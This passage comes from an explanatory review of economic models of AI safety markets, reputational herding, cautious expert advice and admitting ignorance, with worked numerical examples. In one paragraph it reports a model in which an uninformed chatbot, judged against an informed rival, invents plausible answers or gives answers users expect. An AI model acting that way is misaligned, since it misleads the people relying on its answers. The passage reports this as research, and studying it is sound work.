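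The cycle doesn't always restart. With the same payoffs, a population that began with 50 per cent of developers safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45 per cent ended with only unsafe products and no users. The payoffs suggest that, because only a quarter of users follow the careful source at the start, developers begin to abandon safety while users are still moving towards careful advice. If the share of safe developers falls below about 30 per cent before enough users have moved, users do better by avoiding AI altogether.

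In the standard case, da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6 per cent of them led to this collapse. In very large populations, the collapse is permanent, much as it is in Balabanova and colleagues' model once users have left.

The smaller populations did recover, even when they started with only unsafe developers and users who never adopted. They recovered because random switches of strategy occasionally led a developer to try making a safe product and a user to try the careful source. How quickly a real market would recover depends on how often people experiment like this, which the model doesn't estimate.

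### Repeated use and the price of checking

In Bashir and colleagues' model of repeated use, users can check a product as they go, for instance by verifying a chatbot's answers or reading its audit results. The model has three outcomes that can last.

In the first outcome, developers make unsafe products and nobody adopts them, which is stable whenever unsafe products harm users. In the second, developers make unsafe products and everyone adopts them. This is stable when such products still benefit users a little and the penalty for selling them is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, everyone adopts safe products, which is stable when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

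These conditions describe populations in which all users do the same thing. If some users keep checking, developers may keep their products safe even though the penalty is too small to deter them. In Bashir and colleagues' main example, a developer earns 4 points from each round of use, minus 0.5 if the product is safe or a penalty of only 0.1 if it is unsafe. Against a user who never checks, an unsafe developer therefore earns 3.9 points per round and a safe one earns 3.5. But a user who checks leaves after the first unsafe round, so over ten rounds the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 points per round from that user. If everyone is willing to try the product once, being unsafe earns more only when more than about 89 per cent of users never check.

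One user in nine can therefore protect the rest by checking, but only if someone is willing to check. In the simulations of very large populations, when checking took few points from users, developers soon all made safe products. When each check took 0.5 points, an eighth of what a user gains from a safe product, safety rose and fell in cycles. At 1 point per check, most users at first adopted without checking. Developers took advantage of this, users left, and the population drifted towards unsafe products that nobody used.

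Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. When these learners tried a random option one time in a hundred, safe development died out once users lost 2 points per check. When they did so one time in ten, 56 per cent of developers still made safe products at the same 2-point loss. Frequent experimenting keeps a few users checking even when most have stopped, which is enough to make cutting corners risky for developers.

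Bashir and colleagues conclude that policymakers should keep checking cheap, for instance through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations.

### Sources without careers

The careful source in da Fonseca and colleagues' model doesn't choose whether to investigate. It stays careful and remains available even if nobody reads it. A real newsletter or testing organisation that depends on its readers' money might close before they come back.

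Suppose the earlier example has 100 users and an investigation costs the source 30 points in total. If everyone subscribes, each pays 0.3 points. Careful advice is worth at most about 1.07 points to a user, so the source needs at least 29 subscribers to cover its costs. Developers who earn 4 points from an adoption and pay 0.5 for safety behave well even when only 16 users follow the source.

As products become safer and readers leave, a careful source runs out of money before developers have any reason to cut corners. Its closure gives them that reason, and users then have no careful source to return to. Funding from someone other than readers would prevent this.

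In the model, only paying users learn the verdict, but in practice news also spreads for free. If one subscriber posts that a product is unsafe, thousands of people who paid nothing may avoid it. The investigation then has more influence on the developer but earns the investigator no more money, so the number of people who act on a verdict can be a poor measure of what the investigator gains.

Da Fonseca and colleagues consider only harm to the person who uses the product, and say wider harms would need a substantially different model. This leaves out much of AI safety. A chatbot that could help a stranger plan a cyberattack may be just as useful to its user as a safer one. If so, the user loses nothing by adopting it and has no selfish reason to pay for a warning, however accurate. Investigations of such risks need readers who care about other people, or readers such as legislators whose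 job is to act for them.

### Alarm, reassurance and attention

The model's careless source tosses a coin, but real people who comment without investigating usually favor one side. Da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that many commentators, especially on social media, are too enthusiastic about AI or too critical of it, and they suggest adding this bias to future models.

The payoffs already given show part of the effect. A free source that approves every product gives its followers the same payoff as adopting everything, which is 1.7 points when 95 per cent of developers are safe, against 1.39 for the careful source. A free source that condemns every product gives its followers zero, which is better than the careful source's −0.26 when only 20 per cent are safe. In both cases, users do better by following the biased source than by paying for careful advice, so they may have good reason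 to stay loyal to a commentator who always gives the same verdict.

Readers may also prefer alarm or reassurance for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The best evidence that alarm attracts attention comes from experiments on headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 randomised trials from Upworthy, a website that publishes viral stories, covering about 105,000 story variations. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3 per cent, and positive words lowered it.

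The effect is small. Readers clicked about 15 times for every 1,000 times they saw a story, so one more negative word would add roughly one click for every 3,000 views. But because Robertson and colleagues used randomised trials, they could attribute the extra clicks to the wording with some confidence.

Negative news posts on Facebook got about 15 per cent fewer reactions, such as likes, and 13 per cent fewer comments than other posts, according to *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025). Overall, negativity made no clear difference to how often people shared posts. The study covered about 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries from January 2020 to April 2024. The researchers used software to classify the posts and estimated that only about 13 per cent were negative.

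Both findings can be true. Talaga and colleagues compared posts about different events, and people may read about a disaster without wanting to "like" it. The Upworthy trials compared versions of the same story and counted clicks. An author who has already chosen her subject may therefore gain readers with a gloomier headline, even though gloomy subjects get fewer reactions on Facebook.

Neither study was specifically about AI, and neither measured whether the stories were accurate. They offer some evidence on how audiences respond to a commentator's tone, but none on whether readers would notice or reward three weeks of testing.

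## Models of experts who copy others or avoid advice that can visibly fail

A researcher who has spent three weeks testing a model may still not tell her audience what she found. Economists have studied two ways that concern for reputation can cause this. She may *herd*, which means repeating what other experts said even though her own information supports a different conclusion, or she may avoid giving advice that could visibly fail.

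### Agreement as a sign of ability

Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore their own valuable information. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who care about their reputations. In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either able or weak, and neither knows which. Able managers receive useful information and tend to receive the same information, even when it is misleading. Weak managers receive noise, so when two managers agree, both look more able.

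The same reasoning applies to two researchers who test an AI model. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each researcher is equally likely to be able or weak. An able researcher's tests are right 80 per cent of the time, and two able researchers always get the same result. A weak researcher's tests are no better than a coin toss. The first researcher announces that the model is safe, but the second researcher's tests indicate that it is dangerous. The two results cancel out, so the second researcher still thinks the chances are even.

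If she reports her result and the model proves dangerous, the audience knows that the two researchers can't both be able, because able researchers agree. The chance of these two results is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if only she is able, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if only the first researcher is, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if neither is. The audience therefore puts the chance that she is able at 0.4/0.75, or 53 per cent. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other cases.

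| What the second researcher says | Her reputation if the model proves safe | Her reputation if it proves dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", like her colleague | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| "Dangerous", as her tests indicate | 13% | 53% | 33% |

If she and her colleague are both wrong, her reputation falls only slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent, but if she alone is wrong, it falls to 13 per cent. Even being right helps her less when she alone is right than when they both are. She therefore says "safe" whatever her tests show. An audience that understands this will ignore her verdict, so it learns no more from two researchers than from one.

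Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding usually doesn't require able experts to make the same mistakes, though Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. If able researchers' mistakes are independent, the second researcher in the example expects a reputation of 45 per cent whether she says "safe" or "dangerous", so she has no reason to copy. But this holds only because the model was exactly as likely to be safe as dangerous. If people initially think it 60 per cent likely to be safe, she expects 48 per cent from saying "safe" and 42 per cent from saying "dangerous", so she copies her colleague. Shared mistakes do make herding stronger. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that herding is certain to start if the line of experts is long enough.

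The audience loses useful information. In the 60 per cent example, the first researcher's verdict raises the chance that the model is safe to 74 per cent. An honest second verdict would either raise it to 84 per cent or lower it back to 60. A regulator who requires at least a 70 per cent chance of safety would have stopped this release if the second researcher had reported her result.

### Shading towards what people expect

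Concern for reputation can lead an expert to misreport her findings even when she has no colleague to copy. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen studied a single expert whose audience already has an opinion and later learns the truth. In the simplest version, where her test has two possible results, she reports honestly only if the audience's opinion is not too one-sided compared with the accuracy of her test.

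The researcher in the example doesn't know whether she is able, so she expects her tests to be right 65 per cent of the time, the average of 80 and 50. She reports her test result honestly if the audience thinks the model is between 35 and 65 per cent likely to be safe. Suppose the audience puts it at 90 per cent and her tests indicate danger. She should then think the model is 83 per cent likely to be safe. She expects a reputation of 56 per cent if she says "safe" and 34 per cent if she says "dangerous". "Safe" is also her honest best guess, but if she says it, the audience never learns that her result raised the estimated risk from 10 to 17 per cent.

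Giving a more detailed answer generally wouldn't solve this. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, except in special cases, an expert whose evidence can take any value on a continuous scale can't credibly report all of it. If the audience believed whatever she said, she would claim to have seen the evidence that makes her look best. In their main examples, this is evidence closer to what people already expected, because an audience tends to attribute a surprising claim to poor information. The audience allows for this and isn't fooled, but it learns only roughly what she knows.

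A researcher has a reason to play down results that contradict what her readers believe, such as an alarming result when they think AI is harmless or a reassuring one when they expect disaster. Two groups of readers with opposing views could therefore each hear from careful researchers and still disagree more than the evidence warrants.

### Exaggerating to stand out

Concern for reputation can also push experts away from what their audience believes, an effect economists sometimes call anti-herding. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) cites Prendergast and Stole (1996) and Levy (2004) for this result.

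Experts who know how good they are can have a reason to exaggerate how much a test result has changed their minds. Suppose people think an AI model is 80 per cent likely to be safe. An able researcher's tests are right 90 per cent of the time and a weak one's 60 per cent, and both get the result "dangerous". The able researcher should now think the model is 31 per cent likely to be safe, and the weak one 73 per cent, because better evidence justifies a bigger change of mind. If the audience assumes that researchers report their true beliefs, the weak researcher can look able by saying 31 per cent too.

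Ottaviani and Sørensen found that such experts exaggerate when the audience expects to hear their overall estimate. When the audience expects to hear only the evidence the experts received, the experts lean towards the common view, though more capable ones do so less. By this reasoning, people who publish their personal probability of an AI catastrophe may be tempted to exaggerate it, and people who report test results may be tempted to understate surprising ones.

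Competition doesn't change these incentives if experts' errors are independent and each expert cares about her expected reputation, even if she compares it with her rivals'. But if only the top expert gets a prize, such as a television contract, experts may have a reason to say something different from everyone else.

### Advice that can visibly fail

In the models described so far, people learn the truth whatever the expert says. In practice, some advice prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a company follows advice not to launch a product, nobody learns how the launch would have gone.

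Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Safe advice leaves her reputation unchanged. If she recommends the risky option and her client adopts it, everyone sees whether it succeeds. Let G be the value to her of the reputation she gains from a success, L the value of what she loses from a failure, and b any bonus for success. She recommends the risky option when she thinks its chance of success is at least

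L / (G + b + L)

The chance that the client follows her advice doesn't affect how confident she must be, because it scales the possible gain and the possible loss equally. If a failure loses her 30 points and a success gains her 10, she must be 75 per cent confident. A bonus of 20 points for success lowers this to 50 per cent.

Lukyanov and Vlasova's main claim is that advisers with better reputations need more confidence before recommending a risky option, and so recommend risky options less often. The manager example in Holmstrom's paper shows why this might be so. In that example, talented people succeed eight times in ten and others four times in ten. The table applies Bayes' rule to those numbers, assuming that every point of reputation is worth the same to the adviser and that she gets no bonus.

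| Reputation now | After a success | After a failure | Confidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 8% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | 76% |

People already expect a star to succeed, so a success tells them little about her and a failure tells them a lot.

The general result needs a condition. Write G′ and L′ for how fast the gain and the loss change as reputation rises, and p for the confidence she needs. The condition is

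p·G′ − (1 − p)·L′ ≤ 0

In words, the condition is that as an adviser's reputation rises, any growth in her gain from success must not outweigh the growth in her loss from failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova try to derive this from a standard model of expert information, but their derivation contains a sign error. In it, an adviser with a higher initial reputation has a lower reputation after a failure, whereas Bayes' rule gives her a higher one, as in the table. The condition is therefore better treated as an assumption, although it holds in the table.

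Lukyanov and Vlasova also give a counterexample in which success becomes much more valuable as reputation rises. Suppose every adviser loses 10 points for a failure, but an adviser with a reputation of 20 per cent gains 9 points for a success and one with a reputation of 90 per cent gains 23. The first needs to be 53 per cent confident of success to recommend the risky option, and the second only 30 per cent. This could happen if a famous person's correct prediction leads to a book contract while an unknown person's goes unnoticed. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest comparing how often senior and junior advisers recommend risky options and how often their recommendations succeed, but present no such data.

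Another of their papers, *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (October 2025), again concluded that the confidence an adviser needs before giving advice rises with her reputation. The current version, retitled *Endogenous Vindication*, no longer makes this claim. Under extra assumptions, it instead finds that she gives advice only when her reputation is above a cutoff. Without those assumptions, there may be no single cutoff. In one example, an adviser recommends projects at some levels of reputation, stops at higher levels and starts again at still higher ones, so a success can raise her reputation to a level where she stops giving advice.

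The new version focuses on how hard the client works to carry out the advice. Suppose an able expert's favourable assessments are right 90 per cent of the time and a weak one's 60 per cent, and the expert's reputation, meaning the probability that she is able, starts at 50 per cent. If the client puts in so little effort that even a good project works only 40 per cent of the time, a failure lowers her reputation to 46 per cent. If the client's effort makes good projects work 80 per cent of the time, a failure lowers it to 35 per cent, because poor execution is a less likely explanation. When effort becomes easier for clients, an expert may therefore stop recommending projects, even though the projects are now more likely to succeed. Someone who designs a safety method for AI might likewise prefer that companies not test it too thoroughly.

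### Two sources of caution

The expert in *Endogenous Vindication* withholds advice only if she dislikes uncertainty about her future income. If each extra point of reputation is worth at least as much as the last, she always recommends projects that are good enough to carry out. Davies (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, where an expert can recommend an action outright or only under a specific condition. The conditional advice is more accurate if she is competent, but it also shows whether she is competent.

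In one of Davies's examples, the expert has a 25 per cent chance of being competent. Simple advice leads to the right action 50 per cent of the time, and specific advice 60 per cent. If her specific advice proves right, her reputation rises to 37.5 per cent, and if the advice proves wrong, her reputation falls to about 6 per cent. On average it stays at 25 per cent. But if she values reputation by its square root, so that a loss matters more to her than an equal gain, she prefers simple advice once she values a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as the right action. For this reason, a commentator on AI might say that a model "raises concerns" when she could say which users could misuse it and how.

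Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, find that an adviser can be too cautious even if she doesn't mind risk, because her audience doesn't know how confident she is. When she recommends a project, people assume that it is about as promising as the projects she usually recommends. If she has doubts about this one, she knows that it is more likely to fail than they think, so she expects recommending it to lower her reputation on average.

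This can reinforce itself. In the earlier table, the confidence an adviser needs equals the average success rate of the projects she recommends. Her least promising recommendations always fall below that average, so if she cares only about reputation, she drops them. That raises the average and makes her drop more, until she recommends nothing. A personal stake in good results prevents this. In Lukyanov and colleagues' numerical example, an adviser who shares in gains and losses recommends projects with at least a 52.5 per cent chance of success, when 50 per cent would be best for the organisation. That distortion is small, but the numbers are only illustrative.

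In *Endogenous Vindication* and in the models of Davies and of Lukyanov and colleagues, the adviser doesn't know her own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues note that the result can reverse if she does, citing Chen (2015), who found that managers who privately know their ability may take too many risks.

### Paying for honest failures

Lukyanov and colleagues show that an organisation that wants bolder advice can get it more cheaply by compensating the adviser after a failure than by paying a bonus for success. The payment is meant to persuade her to recommend projects she is hesitating over, which fail more often than her other recommendations. A success bonus goes mostly to projects she would have recommended anyway.

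In their example, the organisation wants her to recommend projects with at least a 51 per cent chance of success, and the projects she recommends succeed 63 per cent of the time. To make a recommendation worth one more point to her when she is undecided, the organisation can promise her about 2 points if the project succeeds or about 2 points if it fails. It gives her an average of 1.24 points per recommendation under the first promise and 0.75 under the second, which is 39 per cent less.

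The compensation could be cash, a guarantee that she keeps her job, or a rule that her superiors judge her decision by whether it was defensible when she made it. Lukyanov and colleagues find that the organisation should never remove all of the excess caution, because removing the last of it is worth less than the compensation it requires.

Internal review can provide some of the same protection. Suppose a reviewer sometimes catches a bad project before launch, and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer rejected it or the adviser never proposed it. The adviser's reputation then suffers less than it would after a public failure. But in the numerical example, once the reviewer catches about 5 per cent of bad projects, the adviser needs no further encouragement, and stronger review could make her too bold.

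Compensating an adviser for failure creates a more serious problem when she has to investigate first, because it can remove her reason to do so. Lukyanov and colleagues assume that she receives her information without effort. In Balabanova and colleagues' model of commentators, the penalty for being wrong is part of what makes investigating worthwhile. Suppose the reward for being right is 4 points, the penalty for being wrong is 1, guesses are wrong half the time, every user listens, and investigating takes effort worth 2.4 points. The commentator investigates, because doing so avoids an expected loss of 2.5 points. If she receives 0.5 points in compensation whenever she is wrong, the expected loss falls to 2.25 points and she guesses. Compensation for failure should therefore go only to people who can show that they did the work, for instance by publishing their tests.

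### Release decisions and public warnings

An employee who advises an AI company on releasing a model is in much the same position as these advisers. People will see her mistake if she approves the release and the model causes harm, but they may never find out if she recommends an unnecessary delay. She is therefore likely to be more cautious than her employer would like. It is less clear whether this is bad for the public, because the theoretical models define excess caution by the organisation's own gains and losses, and an AI company may not bear all the losses when others are harmed. Compensating employees after failed releases could then make a company's decisions worse for everyone else.

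A researcher who comments in public may risk more by warning than by staying silent. If she says that a model will cause a serious accident within a year and it doesn't, people can see that she was wrong, whereas saying nothing leaves her reputation unchanged. With a reputation of 50 per cent in the earlier table, she would warn only if she thought an accident at least 60 per cent likely. She would therefore keep quiet about a 20 per cent chance, even though that would surely justify a warning. The same concern for reputation can make a company's adviser too slow to approve a model and an outside researcher too slow to criticise it.

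She could try to avoid this by saying that the chance is 20 per cent, although many readers may still treat a year without an accident as proof that she was wrong. She could also leave out the date and say that such models may eventually cause accidents. No event could then prove her wrong, but her warning would be less useful to someone who has to decide about this model.

If the table is a fair guide, the best-known researchers will be the last to warn. A researcher with a reputation of 20 per cent would speak up at a 48 per cent chance of an accident, and one with a reputation of 90 per cent would wait until it reached 76 per cent. Early warnings would then come mostly from people whom audiences have little reason to trust. But as the counterexample shows, a famous researcher may be the first to speak if she gains much more from a correct warning than an unknown one does.

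Silence also protects an expert's reputation less when people expect a warning. After an accident, a researcher who had access to the AI model and said nothing may lose more standing than one who gave a false alarm. In the reputation models, safe advice reveals nothing about the adviser, an assumption that fits an outside professor better than an evaluator whom a company hired to find dangers.

### Whether reputation makes experts investigate

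Distorted advice may be acceptable if concern for reputation makes experts better informed. Suurmond, Swank and Visser (2004) defended reputation on these grounds, pointing out that it can lead people to gather more information before they decide. We can use the herding example to work out when this happens.

Suppose again that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, researchers' mistakes are independent, and the audience believes that researchers run tests and report them honestly. A correct verdict raises a researcher's reputation from 50 to 62 per cent and a wrong one lowers it to 29 per cent, a difference of about 33 points. She expects to be right 65 per cent of the time if she runs tests, compared with half the time if she guesses. Testing therefore raises her expected reputation by 0.15 × 33, or about 5 points.

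Now suppose another researcher has already tested the model and called it safe. The second researcher can be right 65 per cent of the time by repeating that verdict, as often as if she ran her own tests, so she gains nothing from three weeks of work. Herding thus wastes the information experts have and discourages them from collecting more. A reporter could avoid this by asking both researchers before either has heard the other's answer.

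A one-sided audience has the same effect even when there is no colleague to copy. When most AI models are harmless, a researcher can build a good record by calling every one safe, and tests would improve that record only if they were right more often than that guess. Concern for reputation therefore encourages investigation most when opinion is evenly divided and least when nearly everyone agrees, even if they are wrong.

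Better tests help an expert who mainly wants her audience to act correctly, but they may lead one who mainly wants to protect her reputation to hide her specific advice. In Davies's example, an expert hides it if she values a perfect reputation at more than about three times the right action. If her condition were only half as predictive, that limit would rise to about eight, so an expert who values reputation at five times the right action would share her advice instead of hiding it. Weaker evidence reveals less about her, so she has less to fear from publishing it.

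Her choice also depends on what her employer demands. Suppose, in the same example, that she keeps her job only if her reputation stays at or above its present level. Simple advice is certain to keep it there, while specific advice loses her the job 40 per cent of the time. She therefore gives simple advice unless she values the job less than a quarter as much as the right action. Davies points out that an employer who can't change the wage can get specific advice by guaranteeing her job. A standard slightly above her present reputation would also work, because she could meet it only by giving specific advice that proved right.

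According to Lukyanov and colleagues, Bar-Isaac (2012) showed that letting outsiders see which projects an expert chooses can strengthen or weaken her incentive to gather information.

### Audiences that choose between two speakers

In most of these models, an expert's reward is what people believe about her ability. But often what matters is whether someone picks her, as when an editor chooses a columnist or a parliamentary committee chooses a witness. Hörner and Onuchic show that this choice can make honest advice possible again.

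In their model, a judge listens to two speakers and selects one. One speaker is an expert who knows the truth, and the other is a quack who knows nothing. Both want to be selected. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has her own impression of the truth, which is off by at most a known amount, e. If only one speaker's claim is within e of her impression, she knows that this speaker is the expert. If both claims are, she can't tell which speaker is the expert.

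When both claims are plausible, how the judge chooses between them determines whether the speakers have a reason to be moderate. If she tosses a coin, the quack does best with a claim near the middle of the scale, because such claims are more likely to fit her impression. To prevent this, she has to favour the more extreme claim, meaning the one further from what she would expect in advance. If she favours it by the right amount, the quack has no reason to prefer moderate claims to extreme ones. The expert then does best by telling the truth, because a false claim is less likely to fit what the judge knows.

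If e is 0.5, the judge identifies the expert with certainty about 58 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases she is right half the time, so she selects the expert about 79 per cent of the time overall. When two rival claims are both plausible and one is at the very end of the scale, she picks the extreme one 83 per cent of the time. No other debate format would help her choose better.

The judge doesn't need to learn the truth before she chooses, so the result is especially relevant to AI safety, where the truth may come out late or never. A listener who knows a little about the subject can reward the better-informed speaker immediately.

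There are reasons to doubt that real audiences favour extreme claims by the right amount. The judge in the model has no incentive to do so, since she thinks both speakers are equally likely to be the expert. If she likes alarming claims for their own sake, she may favour them too much, and quacks will supply them. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers talk nonsense and she picks at random. And it assumes that exactly one of the two speakers knows the truth, which is rarely the case when two researchers disagree about AI.

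Hörner and Onuchic apply the model mainly to chatbots. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to choose the better of two answers. If one chatbot has access to the facts and the other can only invent something plausible, these comparisons can be enough to make the informed one answer honestly. When some answers are more common than others, the uninformed one may avoid unusual claims and give answers that the user expects.

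In the model, one speaker is informed and the other isn't, so it doesn't show directly whether speakers would investigate. But it shows how much being informed helps against an uninformed rival. When e is 0.5, the judge selects the expert 79 per cent of the time and the quack 21 per cent, a difference of 58 percentage points. When e is 1, the judge knows less and the difference falls to 33 points. A better-informed audience therefore gives a speaker more reason to investigate, at least while her rival hasn't. If both speakers investigated and learned the truth, each could expect to be selected only half the time.

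## Why experts guess when a question may have no answer yet

Two researchers may disagree about an AI model because nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter. An honest expert would then say "I don't know", but so might someone who never understood the subject. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, analyse what experts do when an audience can't tell such a person from an honest expert. They find that experts who care mainly about reputation won't admit ignorance if the audience will later learn only the right answer, but may do so if the audience will later learn whether anyone could have known it.

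### Able experts and unanswerable questions

In the model, an official asks an expert for advice before choosing a policy. Backus and Little's example is a regulator deciding how strictly to limit emissions of a chemical that may be harmful. An official deciding how tightly to restrict an AI model has much the same problem.

The expert is able with probability p_g, and the question is answerable with probability p_e. An able expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it isn't. A weak expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. Unlike the researchers in the herding example, each expert knows whether she is able. The official initially assigns probability p_1, which is at least one half, to the more likely of the two answers.

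When nobody knows the answer, a moderate policy is best, but bluffing leads the official to act too firmly on guesses. Because he knows that some experts bluff, he also gives too little weight to those who do know the answer.

Suppose that half of experts are able, three questions in ten are answerable, and the official thinks an AI model is 60 per cent likely to be safe. Out of 100 experts, 15 know the answer, 35 are able but know that the question has no answer yet, and 50 are weak. If everyone is honest, 85 of them say "I don't know", and 35 of those 85 are able. An expert who admits ignorance therefore sees her reputation fall from 50 to 41 per cent. In general, her reputation after an admission is

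u = p_g·(1 − p_e) / [p_g·(1 − p_e) + 1 − p_g]

### Why checking the answer may not help

If all other experts are honest, only those who know the answer claim to know it, so the audience is sure that anyone who makes that claim is competent. If nobody will ever check, every expert without an answer would therefore rather bluff than admit it. The audience then has no reason to believe anyone, and experts who care only about reputation convey no information.

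Now suppose that the truth always comes out. An expert who guesses "safe" is right 60 per cent of the time, and an audience that expects honesty then concludes that she is able. If she is wrong, the audience knows that she was bluffing, but it doesn't know that she is weak. An able expert with an unanswerable question has the same 60 per cent chance of guessing right, and so the same temptation to bluff. The wrong guess shows only that she didn't know, which she would also have shown by admitting it. Her reputation falls to 41 per cent either way. On average, guessing gives her 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 41, or 76 per cent. In symbols, she compares

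p_1 + (1 − p_1)·u with u

and the first is always larger.

The audience soon learns that experts bluff, so a correct answer impresses it less. In the example, an expert who guesses still ends up with a reputation of 49 per cent on average, while one who admits she has no answer ends up with 41 per cent if people take this to mean that she didn't know. In the commentator model with silence as a third choice, a large enough penalty for being wrong made experts stop guessing, but here a wrong guess damages an expert's reputation no more than an admission would.

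This argument depends on Backus and Little's assumption that experts who face identical incentives act identically, which prevents the audience from treating a wrong guess as proof of weakness. The standard definition of equilibrium is less strict and allows the audience to be that harsh. In the example, a harsh audience wouldn't be enough to keep everyone honest, because a guess would still be worth 60 per cent. But if 80 per cent of experts were able, an admission would leave an expert at 74 per cent, and a harsh audience could keep everyone honest. Backus and Little report similar results under the standard definition, though the comparisons are less clean.

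Experts might also be honest because they want the official to decide well. Backus and Little (2020), in *Supplemental Information for “I Don’t Know”*, calculate how much an expert would have to care about the decision to be honest. With the example's numbers, and if the answer is later checked, she would have to give the quality of the decision about 2.2 times as much weight as her own reputation.

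### Checking whether anyone could have known

Suppose instead that the official later learns only whether the question was answerable, perhaps because other scientists review the evidence that was available at the time. An able expert who found no answer can now safely say so, because the official will learn that nobody could have known, and her reputation will stay at 50 per cent. If she claimed to know, the official would learn that she was bluffing.

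A weak expert has a harder choice, because she doesn't know what the review will find. There is a 70 per cent chance that the question was unanswerable. If she admits ignorance, her reputation stays at 50 per cent when the question was unanswerable and falls to zero when an able expert would have known the answer, for an average of 0.7 × 50, or 35 per cent. If she claims to know, her reputation rises to 100 per cent when the question was answerable and falls to zero otherwise, for an average of 30 per cent. She therefore admits ignorance too.

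The table gives the average reputation of an expert without an answer when the audience expects honesty.

| What the audience later learns | Weak expert says "safe" | Weak expert says "I don't know" | Able expert says "safe" | Able expert says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| The right answer | 76% | 41% | 76% | 41% |
| Whether the question was answerable | 30% | 35% | 0% | 50% |
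| Both | 18% | 35% | 0% | 50% |

When the official learns only whether the question was answerable, everyone can be honest if (1 − p_e)·p_g is at least p_e, or equivalently

p_e ≤ p_g / (1 + p_g)

In the example, this means at most a third of questions can be answerable. Backus and Little's result also requires experts to care at least slightly about the official's decision. Otherwise, an expert who knows the answer has no particular reason to report it truthfully, because nobody will check the answer.

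If the official later learns the answer as well, this slight concern becomes unnecessary, and the condition is easier to meet:

p_e ≤ p_g / (p_g + p_1)

Up to 45 per cent of questions can then be answerable in the example.

Weak experts guess more as answerable questions become more common. If the only check is whether a question was answerable, they admit ignorance half the time when half of questions are answerable, and never when more than two-thirds are. Able experts still admit ignorance whenever they have no answer. In a field where most questions have answers, "I don't know" may therefore be a sign of ability.

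When more questions are answerable, able experts can answer more of them, but the extra guessing can outweigh this benefit. In the example, the official's loss is the square of the gap between the policy he chooses and the best one. His average loss is 5 per cent higher when half of questions are answerable than when a third are.

### How good the check has to be

If a question is hard but not impossible, an expert who claims to have answered it might be unusually good, so learning that the question was hard doesn't show that she was bluffing. Backus and Little point out that checking difficulty alone can therefore keep experts honest only if some questions are impossible for everyone. They also study a version in which ability and difficulty vary by degree and the audience later learns both the answer and the difficulty. For every expert to be honest in that version, between a fifth and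 a half of questions must be too hard for even the best expert, depending on how easy it is to guess right.

Checking difficulty can also backfire when most questions are answerable, because a weak expert who admits ignorance will probably reveal that she is weak. Suppose three-quarters of questions are answerable, 80 per cent of experts are able, and the official again begins with a 60 per cent belief. If the official checks only difficulty, experts must care at least 3.4 times as much about the decision as about their reputations for all of them to be honest. The threshold is 3.1 times if the official checks nothing and 1.9 times if the official checks only the answer.

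The model also assumes that the check always happens. If it happens only some of the time and the audience otherwise learns nothing, in the original example the chance of a check must be at least 92 per cent for everyone to be honest. If only one question in twenty is answerable, a 55 per cent chance is enough. An occasional review can therefore discourage bluffing about questions that are almost certainly unanswerable, but it is much less effective when an answer might well exist.

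The audience also has to find out what an able expert could have known, and Davies describes a situation in which it can't. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people didn't know which conditions might be relevant to experts' advice, so they couldn't blame experts for leaving a relevant one out. He notes that this became less true as people shared information about the results of vaccination.

### Effort when the truth may never appear

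Backus and Little's experts receive their information without working for it, so the model doesn't show whether they would spend three weeks on tests. The commentator model of Balabanova and colleagues does include that choice, but it assumes that the truth always comes out. One can relax this assumption by multiplying whatever a commentator stands to gain or lose by r, the chance of being checked. Suppose that she gains and loses nothing if the truth stays hidden. Investigating is then better than guessing when

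y·r·p_w·(b_I + c_w) > c_I

Take a full audience (y = 1), a reward of 4, a penalty of 1, and guesses that are right half the time. If investigating lowers the expert's payoff by 0.5, it is worthwhile only when 2.5 × r > 0.5, which means r must be above 0.2.

A commentator who stops investigating may still guess. In this example a guess is worth 1.5 × r, which is positive however small r is. If the penalty were 5 instead of 1, a guess would be worth −0.5 × r and an investigation 4 × r − 0.5, so she would say nothing once r fell below 0.125. A low chance of being checked therefore leads to guessing unless mistakes do a lot of damage to a reputation, in which case it leads to silence.

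Before anyone learns the truth, an audience may also credit a commentator for sounding knowledgeable. This makes speaking more attractive than silence, but it gives her no extra reason to investigate, because a confident guesser gets the same credit.

### Three questions about AI

A reporter might ask a researcher whether a new model will fail a stated test, such as refusing at least 99 of 100 listed requests for help with a cyberattack. If the requests and the scoring rule are public, anyone with access to the model can find out within days. With r at 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the researcher would give up as many as 2.25 points to investigate. The chance that someone checks her answer falls if the company withdraws the model or changes it before others can repeat the test.

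Next, the reporter asks whether criminals will use the model to cause serious harm within two years. The deadline makes the question easier to settle, but criminals rarely say which software they used, and people may disagree about whether the harm was serious or would have happened anyway. If r is 0.3, the researcher would give up as much as 0.75 points to investigate, so an investigation that takes 0.5 points is still worthwhile.

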